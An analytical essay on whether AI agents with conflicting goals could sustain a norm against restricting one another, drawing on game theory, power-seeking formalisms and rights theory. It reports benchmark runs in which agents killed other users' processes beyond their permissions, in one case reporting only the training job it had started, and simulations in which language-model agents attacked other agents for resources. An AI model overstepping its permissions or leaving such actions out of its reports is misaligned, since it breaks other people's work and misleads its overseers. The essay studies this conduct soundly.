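# Can AI Agents with Different Goals Sustain a Norm Against Restricting One Another?

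## The question and the ideas it rests on

Suppose two AI agents share a rented pool of ten processors. One screens molecules for a drug company and is using six processors. The other plans delivery routes for a freight company and needs six. Each agent has enough access to the machine to slow the other's job by flooding the queue with requests, or to kill the job and take its processors. Their goals are unrelated and conflict only because both require processors.

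A *non-interference norm* is a shared rule against restricting another agent's ability to pursue its goals, except as the rule allows. Whether agents like these two, which share no owner or purpose, could keep to such a rule is partly a question of game theory and partly an empirical question about how AI agents behave.

Conflicts of this kind are easy to produce with current systems. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 test cases in which a running task already holds something a newly launched agent needs, such as a file lock, a network port, disk space or a meeting room. The agent was technically able to stop the running task but had not been given permission to do so. Across 17 language models, the agent finished its own job and left the other task broken in 44.5 percent of runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 was asked to start a training job on the available graphics processor.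 It found a live service using the processor, killed it, started the training and reported only that training was under way. Ignorance of the conflict explains little of this behavior, since the agents explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs and deliberately interfered anyway in more than two thirds of those.

The displaced party in these tests was an ordinary program, which could not retaliate, object or remember what happened. The 44.5 percent therefore measures how often agents take what they need when nothing stops them, not how two agents would treat each other. Xie and colleagues also describe their cases as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen in real use. Still, the tests clearly show a temptation that a non-interference norm would have to overcome.

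### Agents, and three ways in which they differ

There is no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, lists four properties that an agentic system has to some significant degree. It can reach a goal without exact instructions, its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation, it acts as if it were pursuing an objective, and it plans over many steps. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar account, and adds the use of tools and adaptation to changing circumstances. Acting "as if" is enough for the argument here, because game theory requires only that a system's choices fit some ranking of outcomes, whether or not the system wants anything in a richer sense.

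Agents can differ in their final goals, in the model that drives them, and in who owns them. They can easily differ in one of these ways but not the others. For example, two rival firms can run their agents on the same model, and agents built on three different models can work on the same project for one firm. The term *heterogeneous agents* is best reserved for agents that differ in final goals, because sustaining a non-interference norm is a problem only for them.

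Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, distinguish goals from roles. A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that together produce one piece of software have different roles, but none has an objective it could pursue against the others. Traders in a market may all have the same goal on paper, to maximize their own profit, but this puts them in competition because each seeks profit for a different account. Agents have different goals in the relevant sense if one could keep pursuing its objective when doing so conflicts with another's.

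Most experiments vary only the model, which is the easiest of the three to swap. But if agents built on different models get along while working toward a shared goal, we can't infer how agents with conflicting goals would behave. In the simulated agent societies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the agents mostly had cooperative goals or none that were clearly their own. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, hosts agents with many different owners, but we can't tell from its public record whether those agents have stable goals or are just carrying out their users' latest prompt. An agent's behavior can also depend on its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Xie and colleagues ran the same model on the same case under two different harnesses, the decision whether to interfere changed in 17.9 percent of comparisons.

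Owners matter because, for now, agents get their goals from them and from developers. As of December 2025, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, knew of no software agent that set its own goals without an overall goal fixed beforehand by its developers. The drug company's agent screens molecules because the drug company told it to. If it kills the freight company's job, it probably does so to get the screening done, not because sabotage is one of its goals.

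### What makes a rule a norm

A rule printed in a user agreement is not yet a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the most detailed account of the difference in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). In her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it on the condition that they have two expectations. The *empirical expectation* is a member's belief that enough others follow the rule. The *normative expectation* is its belief that enough others think it should follow the rule, and perhaps that they are ready to punish it if it does not. A norm can therefore exist without anyone following it, if everybody would comply given these expectations but nobody has them.

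The conditional preference is the most important part of the definition. An agent following a social norm would stop if it came to believe that others were no longer complying. Brushing one's teeth is a habit, because somebody who does it every morning would carry on if the rest of the town stopped. Bicchieri treats moral rules as unconditional too, since the reason for not killing people is not that others refrain from it.

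A developer might train an agent never to interfere with other agents, whatever they do. That agent would be showing *restraint*, meaning that it forgoes interference that would benefit it immediately, but by Bicchieri's test it would not be following a social norm. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) makes the same distinction between norms and stable social preferences such as a dislike of inequality. The distinction matters in practice because other agents can take from an unconditionally restrained agent without risking retaliation from it.

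On Bicchieri's account, it can make sense to credit software with expectations, at least when asking whether agents have a norm. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which show up in what somebody would do if circumstances changed, and she allows that people follow most norms without thinking about them. An agent has the dispositions her definition requires if its behavior changes in the right way when the evidence about other agents changes. The harder condition may be that the agent must know it is in the relevant kind of situation. An agent can hardly have expectations about others it doesn't know exist, and *ToolSched* (2026), a paper on agents that share a single machine, notes that an agent running inside a container (a walled-off working environment) is by default unaware of agents in other containers.

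### The interference game

In the simplest model of the two agents' situation, each agent chooses once whether to interfere or refrain, without knowing what the other will do. If both refrain, they take turns with the processors and each gets a payoff of 3. If only one interferes, it has the pool to itself and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both interfere, each spends much of its effort on sabotage and repair, and gets 1. In the table, the first number in each cell is agent A's payoff.

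| | B refrains | B interferes |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A interferes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers measure how well each agent does by its own goal. The basic argument doesn't need a common scale for molecules and delivery routes. It requires only that each agent rank its own four outcomes in this order.

If B refrains, A gets 5 by interfering and 3 by refraining. If B interferes, A gets 1 by interfering and 0 by refraining. Interfering is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both interfere and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a *mixed-motive* game, in which the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide.

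An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual interference is the only equilibrium of this game. An agent that switches to restraint alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, while an agent that abandons mutual restraint alone raises its payoff from 3 to 5. Promising beforehand to refrain doesn't change these payoffs if nothing enforces the promise.

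How, then, can a norm of restraint be an equilibrium? Bicchieri's answer is that the norm changes the game. For someone who accepts the norm, a violation carries a cost beyond the material payoff, and she writes this as

U = π − k × L

where π is the material payoff, L is the largest loss that the violation inflicts on anyone other than the violator, and k is the player's sensitivity to the norm, which is zero for a player that does not care about it. In the interference game a lone interferer costs its victim 3, the difference between the 3 it would have had and the 0 it gets. The interferer's utility is then 5 − 3k, which falls below the 3 it would get by refraining as soon as k is greater than 2/3. If both agents are at least that sensitive, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

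Mutual interference also remains an equilibrium. Bicchieri's formula makes a norm-follower dislike being the victim of a violation as much as committing one, so restraint against an interferer is now worth less than 0, and nobody wants to be the only one refraining. The norm has turned a game whose only equilibrium is bad into a coordination game, which has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and where each agent wants to do what the other does. Which one they reach depends on their expectations, and the good one requires fairly optimistic expectations. With k equal to 1, refraining is the better choice only if the agent thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to refrain. Even for an extremely sensitive agent, this threshold never falls below one half. People seem to behave roughly this way. In the laboratory experiments that Bicchieri cites, cooperation starts high and then drops steeply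 once some players have defected.

It is much less clear where k would come from in an AI agent. Bicchieri gives three reasons people comply with a norm: they fear punishment, they like to please, or they accept that others' expectations are legitimate. An agent whose final goal concerns molecules has neither of the last two reasons unless somebody built it in, and different developers might build in different amounts, or none. Fear of punishment, or its functional equivalent, depends less on the agent's character. If every act of interference reliably brought a fine of more than 2, refraining would be the better choice whatever the other agent did, even if k were zero. The chance of meeting the same agent again can have a similar effect. For agents with unrelated goals, such external consequences seem a more dependable basis for the norm, provided that something actually produces them.

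### Where the question comes from

The problem is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described a "state of nature" in which people live without any common power over them. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, everybody has reason to strike first, and all are worse off for it. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone in awe. A century later, David Hume thought that rules of justice could rest simply on each person's expectation that the others will keep them too, which is why Bicchieri counts Hume's justice among the social norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* still presents norms as a common answer to the question of how social order arises and lasts. A non-interference norm among AI agents is closer to Hume's proposal than to Hobbes's, although a platform operator could act as a sovereign.

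Computer scientists began studying norms through their work on multi-agent systems, in which several software agents interact. Much of the early interest was in teams. *Transient Diversity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lybäck 1999), a master's thesis with an experiment on simulated robot soccer, lists hardware, software, roles and individual traits among the things that make agents differ, and norms among those that make them more alike. The soccer players in that experiment shared the goal of winning the match. Later research on agents that learn by trial and error turned to games with opposed goals, such as chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and so the players have no reason to cooperate.

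Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, argued that the field was neglecting the many cases in between. By their count, 10 to 15 percent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning papers went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics, even though most possible two-player games contain some common interest. They distinguished "vertical" problems, in which a machine should do what its human principal intends, from "horizontal" ones, in which several principals have preferences that all count. Cooperative AI, the field they proposed, takes the agents' preferences as given and studies how the agents can do better together. The two agents in the processor pool are a horizontal problem, because each may obey its owner perfectly and still wreck the other's work. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that skill at cooperating can be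 used to exclude or coerce outsiders.

### What a lasting norm needs

First, the agents need the same idea of what the norm forbids. The freight company's agent might regard killing a job as interference, or it might regard the drug company's hold on six of the ten processors as the original interference and its own act as correcting it. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, an agent could not tell from its technical privileges who owned the running task or whether anyone had authorized its removal, so even a scrupulous agent would have had to ask.

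Agreeing on what a norm says does not give agents a reason to follow it. Xie and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' instructions asking them to avoid affecting existing processes, but the agents faced no penalty for disobeying it. The rate of successful takeovers fell by about six percentage points in matched comparisons, and the overall rate was still 38.2 percent.

Enforcement could penalize violations, but someone has to carry it out, and this may be the hardest of the three requirements to meet. Someone must first detect the violation. In 31.9 percent of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Whoever detects a violation must then spend time, computing capacity or goodwill on a penalty that mostly benefits other agents, so each agent would do better to leave enforcement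 to someone else.

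## What the norm would forbid

Any version of the norm would forbid the freight company's agent from killing the drug company's screening job. But if the pool auctioned its processors and the freight company's agent outbid the drug company's, the screening would also stop, and the drug company's agent would lose the same six processors. A norm that forbids everything that leaves another agent less able to pursue its goals would therefore forbid buying things that another agent wants.

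Destroying another agent's data and emptying its account are easy to classify, but coercion is harder. Suppose the freight agent threatens to flood the queue unless it gets the processors. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, describes a pure negative view of liberty, going back to Hobbes, on which only physical prevention makes anyone less free. The threatened agent can still refuse, but if the threat is sincere, it can no longer both refuse and keep its job running. A sincere threat therefore removes an option, while a bluff removes none and may work just as well. A lie can also work without removing an option. If the freight agent falsely reports that the six processors are faulty, the drug company's agent may give them up even though all its options are still open.

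A hundred agents can also exhaust a shared quota of database requests without any one of them using much of it. An agent with idle processors can refuse to lend them to another agent. *Equal Negative Liberty and Welfare Rights* describes a right against forcible interference that others can satisfy by doing nothing, and on that view a refusal to help restricts nobody. That conclusion is harder to defend if the test for restriction is how much the other agent is able to do.

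### Two measures of ability

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a range of goals, and write the formal version in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being there. V*(s) is the most reward it could collect from s onward, and E averages over goals drawn from a chosen distribution. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts relative to this one. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total over future steps into an average per step.

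In a simplified processor pool, an agent with six processors can either run its job or sit idle, and an agent with fewer can only sit idle. Each outcome is worth a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent with only one outcome gets 1/2 on average. An agent with a choice of two takes the better one, which averages 2/3. So while the drug company's agent holds the processors, its POWER is 2/3 and the freight agent's is 1/2. If the freight agent seizes them, its POWER rises to 2/3 and the drug company's agent drops to 1/2.

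The seizure lowers the POWER of the drug company's agent by 1/6. But if that agent keeps the processors, the freight agent has 1/6 less than it would if they were free. Whichever agent has them, the other has less POWER than it could have had, and the formula does not single out either as the violator. Suppose instead that all ten processors are idle when both agents arrive. A rule against lowering anyone's POWER would stop either from taking six. If both obeyed, both would stay at 1/2, the same POWER they would have if they had wrecked each other's jobs.

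The numbers also depend on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues point out that some distributions assign the greatest possible POWER even to a dead end. If the distribution included only goals best served by idleness, losing six processors would not reduce an agent's POWER. A rule could refer to each agent's actual goal instead, but someone would have to find out what that goal is, and every agent has a reason to exaggerate how much it needs.

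Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, extended the measure to several agents. In this version, an agent's POWER is the best expected reward it could get given the other agents' strategies, averaged over its possible goals. This accounts for sincere threats, because the threatened response is part of the other agent's strategy. In constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, their total POWER is at least that number and equals it only in equilibrium. For example, two beginners at chess both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's bad moves, although only one will. As they improve, those chances disappear. A ban on lowering others' POWER, read literally, would therefore forbid an agent in such a game from correcting its own mistakes.

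Measuring empowerment doesn't require choosing a goal distribution. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register, or roughly how much the agent can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. In the simplified pool, the agent with six processors can bring about two distinguishable outcomes, so it has one bit of empowerment, while the other agent has zero. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure by treating other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. By this measure, an agent can lower another's empowerment just by acting nearby, whatever it intends.

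Neither measure captures lying well. POWER assumes that the agent makes the best choice available, so a lie that removes none of the agent's choices doesn't change its POWER. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's estimate of it, which depends on its model of the world, and a lie may change only the estimate. A norm built on either measure would need a separate clause against deception.

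### Whose processors are they?

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner arrived at a similar difficulty in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). He counts a person as unfree to do something if and only if another person's act makes it impossible. If you put a can of beer in your refrigerator, you become free to fetch it and your neighbor becomes unfree to fetch it. Steiner concludes that the total amount of liberty is constant and only its distribution can change.

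That is probably too strong. David Schmidtz's review *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996, later republished on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians) notes that both players in a tennis match are free to concede it, even though they can't both do so. The agents' total POWER isn't constant either. In the simplified pool, it is 7/6 while one agent holds the processors, 1 if each wrecks the other's job, and 4/3 if the pool grows to twelve. So the norm has something to protect. But Steiner's argument is still partly right. When two agents need the same thing at the same time, one agent's freedom to use it is the other's unfreedom, and an instruction to restrict nobody doesn't settle which of them should have it.

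Steiner's solution is to require that rights be *compossible*, meaning that everyone can exercise theirs at once without conflict. This rules out rights to achieve a goal. If both agents have a right to enough capacity to finish their jobs, the pool can't supply both. Rights to particular things at particular times are compossible. For example, one agent could have a right to processors one to six from two o'clock until four, and the other could have a right to the same processors from four until six. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) argues that Steiner was wrong to think that rights must never overlap, since two actions can overlap and still both be possible. Two agents can usually read the same file at once, for example.

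Steiner also distinguishes *vested* liberties, which other people have a duty not to obstruct, from *naked* ones. His example of a naked liberty is the use of a public telephone. Others may stop you from calling by using the phone first, but not by assaulting you or taking your coins. Likewise, an agent may take unreserved processors before another does, but may not kill a rival's process to get them.

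Schmidtz objects that nobody can look up such precise rights in advance. In practice, judges work them out when a dispute arises, so the specification results from the settlement and can't have produced it. This is less of a problem in a processor pool than in a town, because a scheduler can record reservations to the second. But it still applies to things nobody thought to list, such as memory bandwidth or a supplier's willingness to keep answering both agents' emails.

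The norm therefore needs an *entitlement baseline*, a prior assignment of resources and options that determines which acts count as restrictions. Different baselines can classify the same act differently. If agents are entitled to whatever they already hold, the freight agent's seizure is a violation. But if they are entitled to equal shares, the drug company's agent already held one processor too many. Equal shares also work badly here, because five processors are useless to an agent that needs six, and taking turns would serve both better. The rental contract might settle the matter if it covers this kind of dispute and both agents can read it.

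Latecomers are a further complication. In Steiner's scheme, two people who divide twelve acres get six each, and when a third arrives, each is entitled to the value of four acres. Schmidtz replies that the first two could just as well agree on equal shares for themselves and nothing for anyone who comes later. This problem would come up constantly among software agents, because an owner who can launch fifty more agents in a minute can claim fifty more equal shares, unless the baseline counts owners instead of agents.

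An experiment with simulated assistants shows how much the baseline matters. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one user in a small grid world that also contained a bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have had with a reference assistant that moved at random. This happened in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training objective. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and some that had the ability to freeze the bystander did so repeatedly. The count also included a layout in which the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box and the assistant left the box there.

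The assistant had done nothing to the trapped bystander, but it counted as disempowering because an assistant moving at random would sometimes have shifted the box by accident. If Yang and colleagues had compared it with an assistant that never moved, leaving the box alone would not have counted as disempowering. Whether refusing to help breaks the norm can therefore depend entirely on the choice of comparison, and the concept of empowerment doesn't determine which comparison to use.

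### Protected choices that nobody likes

Even a clear baseline whose terms can all be met at once can leave every agent worse off by its own standards. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no method of ranking social outcomes can meet two modest demands whatever preferences people have. One is that at least two people each get to decide some personal matter. The other is that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, the method ranks it higher.

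Sen's example, as retold on the economics website Econlib, concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Mr. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Mr. Lewd read it. Mr. Lewd would most like Prude to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so if society also follows that shared preference, its ranking is circular.

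Two agents could easily end up in this position. Suppose the pool has a license to install an untested scheduling patch on only one agent's processors. The drug company's agent is cautious and would prefer that nobody install it, but would rather install it itself than let the freight agent do so, because it trusts its own testing more. The freight agent would most like the drug company's agent to install the patch and share the results, but would rather install it itself than have nobody do so. If each agent controls its own processors, the drug company's agent declines the patch and the freight agent installs it. Neither has violated the norm, but both would have preferred that the drug company's agent install the patch.

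Sen's theorem doesn't make the norm incoherent, because a rule against interference doesn't have to guarantee the best outcome. But the theorem does give the agents a reason to want a consent clause, so that they can trade their protected choices. The freight agent could promise to leave the patch alone if the drug company's agent installs it. Steiner would allow such a trade, since he holds that a right includes the power to waive it. But once the freight agent is bound by its promise, the drug company's agent would rather not install the patch, so someone has to enforce that agent's side of the deal.

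A more demanding norm might forbid agents even to have the power to interfere at will, in line with Philip Pettit's "republican" account of freedom. But *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List 2004) showed that Pettit's account is vulnerable to a version of the same paradox.

### Boundaries as a shared starting point

If the norm depends on a baseline, agents with nothing in common need a way to arrive at the same one. Andrew Critch, a co-author of the POWER paper, has proposed that very different agents could independently discover a norm of respecting boundaries. He uses "boundary" to mean a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a firewall. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side.

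Critch argues that such boundaries, unlike fashions, aren't arbitrary. Agents can't exist or function without them, so an agent that asks which rules agents in general could accept is likely to think of respecting boundaries. Boundaries also make bargaining simpler. Each party to a negotiation needs to know what it will have if the talks fail, and it can't know that unless the others will respect its boundaries. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* supports Critch with a game-theoretic argument that it makes sense for agents to preserve boundaries over time. But Critch doubts that the norm is compelling enough for AI systems to find and obey it automatically.

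In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to an ethic of boundaries but doesn't claim that many agents would converge on it. He asks when exactly something becomes "someone's", and whether wild animals have rights to their territory. He also observes that many goals concern the whole world. An agent that wants as much of something as possible, everywhere, has a reason to care what happens inside other agents' boundaries, and it may see those boundaries only as obstacles even if it understands where they are.

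It is also unclear where a software agent's boundary would be. It might surround the running process, the container, the account, the model's weights or all of the copies together. Critch's proposal seems most useful for things that clearly belong to one agent, such as its private memory and passwords, where almost any baseline would give the same answer. It helps much less with the shared pool of processors that the two agents in the example are fighting over, because the pool lies outside both agents' boundaries.

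### The exception for enforcement

A sanction, meaning a penalty for a violation, usually restricts the offender. Suspending the freight agent's account for a day, for example, prevents the agent from planning any routes. Without an exception, the norm would forbid its own enforcement. *Equal Negative Liberty and Welfare Rights* states the usual solution, which is that those who infringe the rights of others lose some of their own, and their victims gain certain liberties to use force to protect themselves. Carlsmith adds the familiar limits that defensive force must be necessary and proportionate.

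Proportionality can conflict with deterrence. In the interference game, a sanction that always followed a violation had to reduce the offender's payoff by more than 2 to deter it. If only half of all violations are detected, the reduction has to be more than 4, but a rule that capped sanctions at the harm done would allow no more than 3. Under that cap, an agent can expect to gain from interfering whenever the chance of being caught is below two thirds. The norm therefore needs either sanctions larger than the harm or good detection.

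The exception also gives agents an obvious pretext for restricting one another. The freight agent believes in equal shares, so it can call its seizure of the processors a sanction. The drug company's agent believes in first possession, so it retaliates, and the freight agent counts the retaliation as a second offense. Both are sincerely enforcing the norm as they understand it. The exception is therefore much more dangerous if each agent can judge its own case than if it requires a finding by somebody else, or at least a public record of who was entitled to what.

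Even perfectly specified rights don't remove every conflict. Schmidtz reports Steiner's concession that an enforcer who can stop only one of two violations must fail in one of its duties. The norm would need to include a rule for which victim to protect first, or the agents would have to accept that some violations get no response.

### A narrow norm and a broad one

The *narrow* version of the norm forbids attack, theft and coercion. The *broad* version forbids any act that leaves another agent with fewer options than it would have had if the first agent had done nothing. Both make an exception for enforcement.

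| Act | Narrow version | Broad version | What a checker would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying a job or its data | Forbids | Forbids | Who did it, and whose job it was |
| Taking reserved processors | Forbids | Forbids | Who held the reservation |
| Threatening sabotage | Forbids | Forbids, unless it was a bluff | What the message meant, and whether the sender would have acted |
| Lying about faulty processors | Permits, unless a clause is added | Unclear, since the options remain | What the liar knew |
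| Outbidding | Permits | Forbids | What the loser could otherwise have done |
| Using up a shared quota | Permits | Forbids | How much each user contributed to the shortage |
| Refusing to lend idle processors | Permits | Permits, but not if the comparison is with a more helpful agent | What the agent would have done by default |

The narrow version is much easier to check. Except for threats, its violations are events that a system log can record, so a checker only has to compare the log with a list of entitlements. The broad version requires an estimate of what somebody could have done if events had gone differently. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment on a grid of 25 squares by sampling many possible futures three steps ahead, and exact calculation is intractable in large environments. Options are also hard to count. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* asks whether the right to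 marry the person of your choice is one action or an enormous number of them, and why freedom of conscience should matter no more than the freedom to count blades of grass.

Agents would also have to give up more to obey the broad version. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the user's and the bystander's empowerment together, the bystander gained in about half of the layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered it. But the user earned significantly less reward. If an agent working for a company caused such a loss, its owner would notice.

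The narrow version does not protect agents from being excluded slowly and lawfully. Carlsmith imagines a group of law-abiding people who love paperclips and are more productive than everyone else. They steal nothing, coerce nobody and trade fairly, and eventually most of the world's resources go into paperclips. A narrow norm would not forbid this, nor would it forbid an agent from buying all the processing time for the next ten years.

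Agents may disagree about which version to adopt, since a rich agent loses more under the broad one. A workable compromise is to keep the narrow version and add to the list of entitlements. If the pool gives each agent a fixed share of the database quota, an agent that exceeds its share is taking what belongs to others, which the narrow version already forbids. A cap on how much processing time one owner may reserve would restrict the buyer in the same way. For each addition, the agents have to decide who should have what before the shortage begins.

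## Why agents with unrelated goals may gain from restricting one another

The freight company's agent interferes with drug research only because it needs processors, which are useful to almost any agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the general idea, known as *instrumental convergence*, whose best-known advocates are Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Some means, such as staying in operation, money, information and computing power, help with so many final goals that we should expect most agents to pursue them. Agents that don't care about each other's goals can therefore still compete for the means to their own.

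An agent might restrict another to take something from it, as the freight agent does. It might also do so just to keep the other from getting in its way later, even if the other has nothing it wants. Dividing the processors well would remove much of the reason for theft, but an agent could still prefer other agents to be less capable.

### Two agents on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used simulations to test whether unrelated goals are enough to produce that preference. Their simplest world is a three-by-three grid. Agent H stands for a human and agent A for a powerful AI. Each can be in any of the nine cells, even the same one, so there are 81 joint states. A goal assigns each joint state a random value between 0 and 1.

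H first learned the best way to pursue its goal while A moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze H's behavior and let A learn the best response to it. They repeated this for many pairs of goals to calculate each agent's POWER (its average ability to achieve a wide range of goals) in every joint state.

When the two agents always had the same goal, their POWER was perfectly correlated across the 81 states, as must be the case mathematically. H benefited from A's options as well as its own. H's POWER was slightly higher when A was in the center and H was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because A was better at using the center.

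When the goals were statistically independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. H was best off in the center with A in a corner, and lost POWER if A was in the center too. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment by default". When the goals were partly shared, the correlation of POWER rose to zero once the correlation between the goals reached about 0.2. That threshold depends strongly on how Harris and Suo mixed the shared and unshared goals, so it probably doesn't carry over to other settings.

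A's options can leave H worse off, even though the agents can pass through each other, because their goals assign values to joint states. Each agent therefore cares where both of them are. If each cared only about its own cell, the other's position would make no difference. "Independent goals" here means unrelated preferences about the same world, which is a stronger condition than having separate concerns. The drug company's agent, for example, has separate concerns because it doesn't care where the trucks go. An agent whose goal concerns the whole world is much more like the agents on the grid.

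Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells and tested what happened when they could no longer share a cell. The effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked, which the discount factor γ controls.

| Correlation between the agents' POWER | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

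For short-sighted agents, the new rule made the conflict a little milder, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so preferred to keep apart. For far-sighted agents, it made the conflict worse. A now had the most POWER when it was about to trap H in a dead-end corridor. When Harris and Suo varied γ, they noticed that A began to benefit from this rather abruptly, somewhere above 0.9. A gains only because H can no longer move around and disturb the states A wants, not because A takes anything that H has.

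These results come from a one-sided contest. H learned its behavior in a world where A moved at random, and it can't adapt, retaliate or bargain once A starts optimizing, while A knows exactly how H will behave. The model therefore can't represent two agents that want the same house built but hoard materials because neither is sure what the other will do. The results also don't suggest that the stronger agent always has a reason to restrict the weaker one, since A's POWER hardly depended on where H was when the agents could share cells. The weaker agent would have been the main one to gain from restricting the other, but it had no way to do so.

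### Agents that learn to attack

Experiments with agents that learn at the same time give more mixed results. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a fixed time. It can also fire a beam at its rival. Hitting the rival earns no reward in itself, but two hits remove the rival from the game for a while.

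After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce and less when they were plentiful. They also fired more if a hit removed the rival for longer. Since the only benefit of firing was access to more apples, the agents had learned to restrict each other purely as a means of getting them. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, like those of the interference game.

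Language models don't start from nothing in this way, and their behavior seems to depend on more than incentives. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed pairs of language-model agents with very little energy next to each other in a simulated world without food. They gave the agents no goal, but told them they would die without energy and could kill another agent to take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent. GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 16.7 percent.

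I would not rely much on the exact rates. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per condition, and much newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Still, models facing identical incentives behaved very differently. Scarcity gives an agent a reason to attack, but whether it attacks also depends on its training and on how the situation is described to it.

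### When one agent's gain must be another's loss

The prospects for a norm would be worst in a constant-sum game. Stavrianos's lower bound on total POWER in such games has a short proof. Each player draws a goal from a distribution that everyone knows, and then all of them choose their actions at the same time. A player's POWER counts the best reward it could get, which is never less than the reward it does get. If the rewards always add up to c, then

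total POWER ≥ total expected reward = c

The two totals are equal exactly when every player already gets the best reward it can, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the pool has two queues and one free hour of processing, worth 1 to whichever agent gets it. The drug company's agent submits its job to one queue, and the freight agent floods one of the two. If they pick the same queue, the freight agent gets the hour. Otherwise the drug company's agent does. Now suppose the drug company's agent always uses the left queue and the freight agent always floods the right one. The drug company's agent gets the hour every time, but the freight agent could get it by switching queues, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. The same hour counts twice because one agent has it and the other could take it. If both pick a queue at random, neither can get the hour more than half the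 time, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total falls to 1.

Once the players in such a game stop making mistakes, one can gain POWER only if another loses it. A non-interference norm could then only divide a fixed amount of POWER among them. An agent that expected to get more by fighting would have no reason to accept the norm, and the others could get it to agree only by giving up as much as they would lose by fighting.

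The theorem is simple and clearly correct, but applying it to trained agents requires some care. Turner later warned against treating a reward function as a description of what an agent wants. Rewards shape an agent's behavior during training, but they don't necessarily become its goal.

Most real conflicts aren't constant-sum, if only because fighting uses up resources. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which still uses the Gathering game, notes that attacks waste time and reduce the agents' total welfare. In the interference game, the payoffs add up to 6 if both agents refrain, 5 if one interferes and 2 if both do. Total POWER varies even more. It is 10 when both refrain, because each could get 5 by interfering with the other, and 2 when both interfere, because neither can get more than 1. Much of what the agents lose when both interfere is the power to betray each other, but they also lose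 4 units of actual payoff, which makes a norm worth having for both of them.

Games in which all players have identical rewards are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. Stavrianos suspects that each player in such a game has as much POWER as if it could choose everyone's actions. This seems right only if the players coordinate. Two agents might both prefer a new file format and still be stuck with the old one, because neither gains by switching alone.

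### What another agent's abilities are worth

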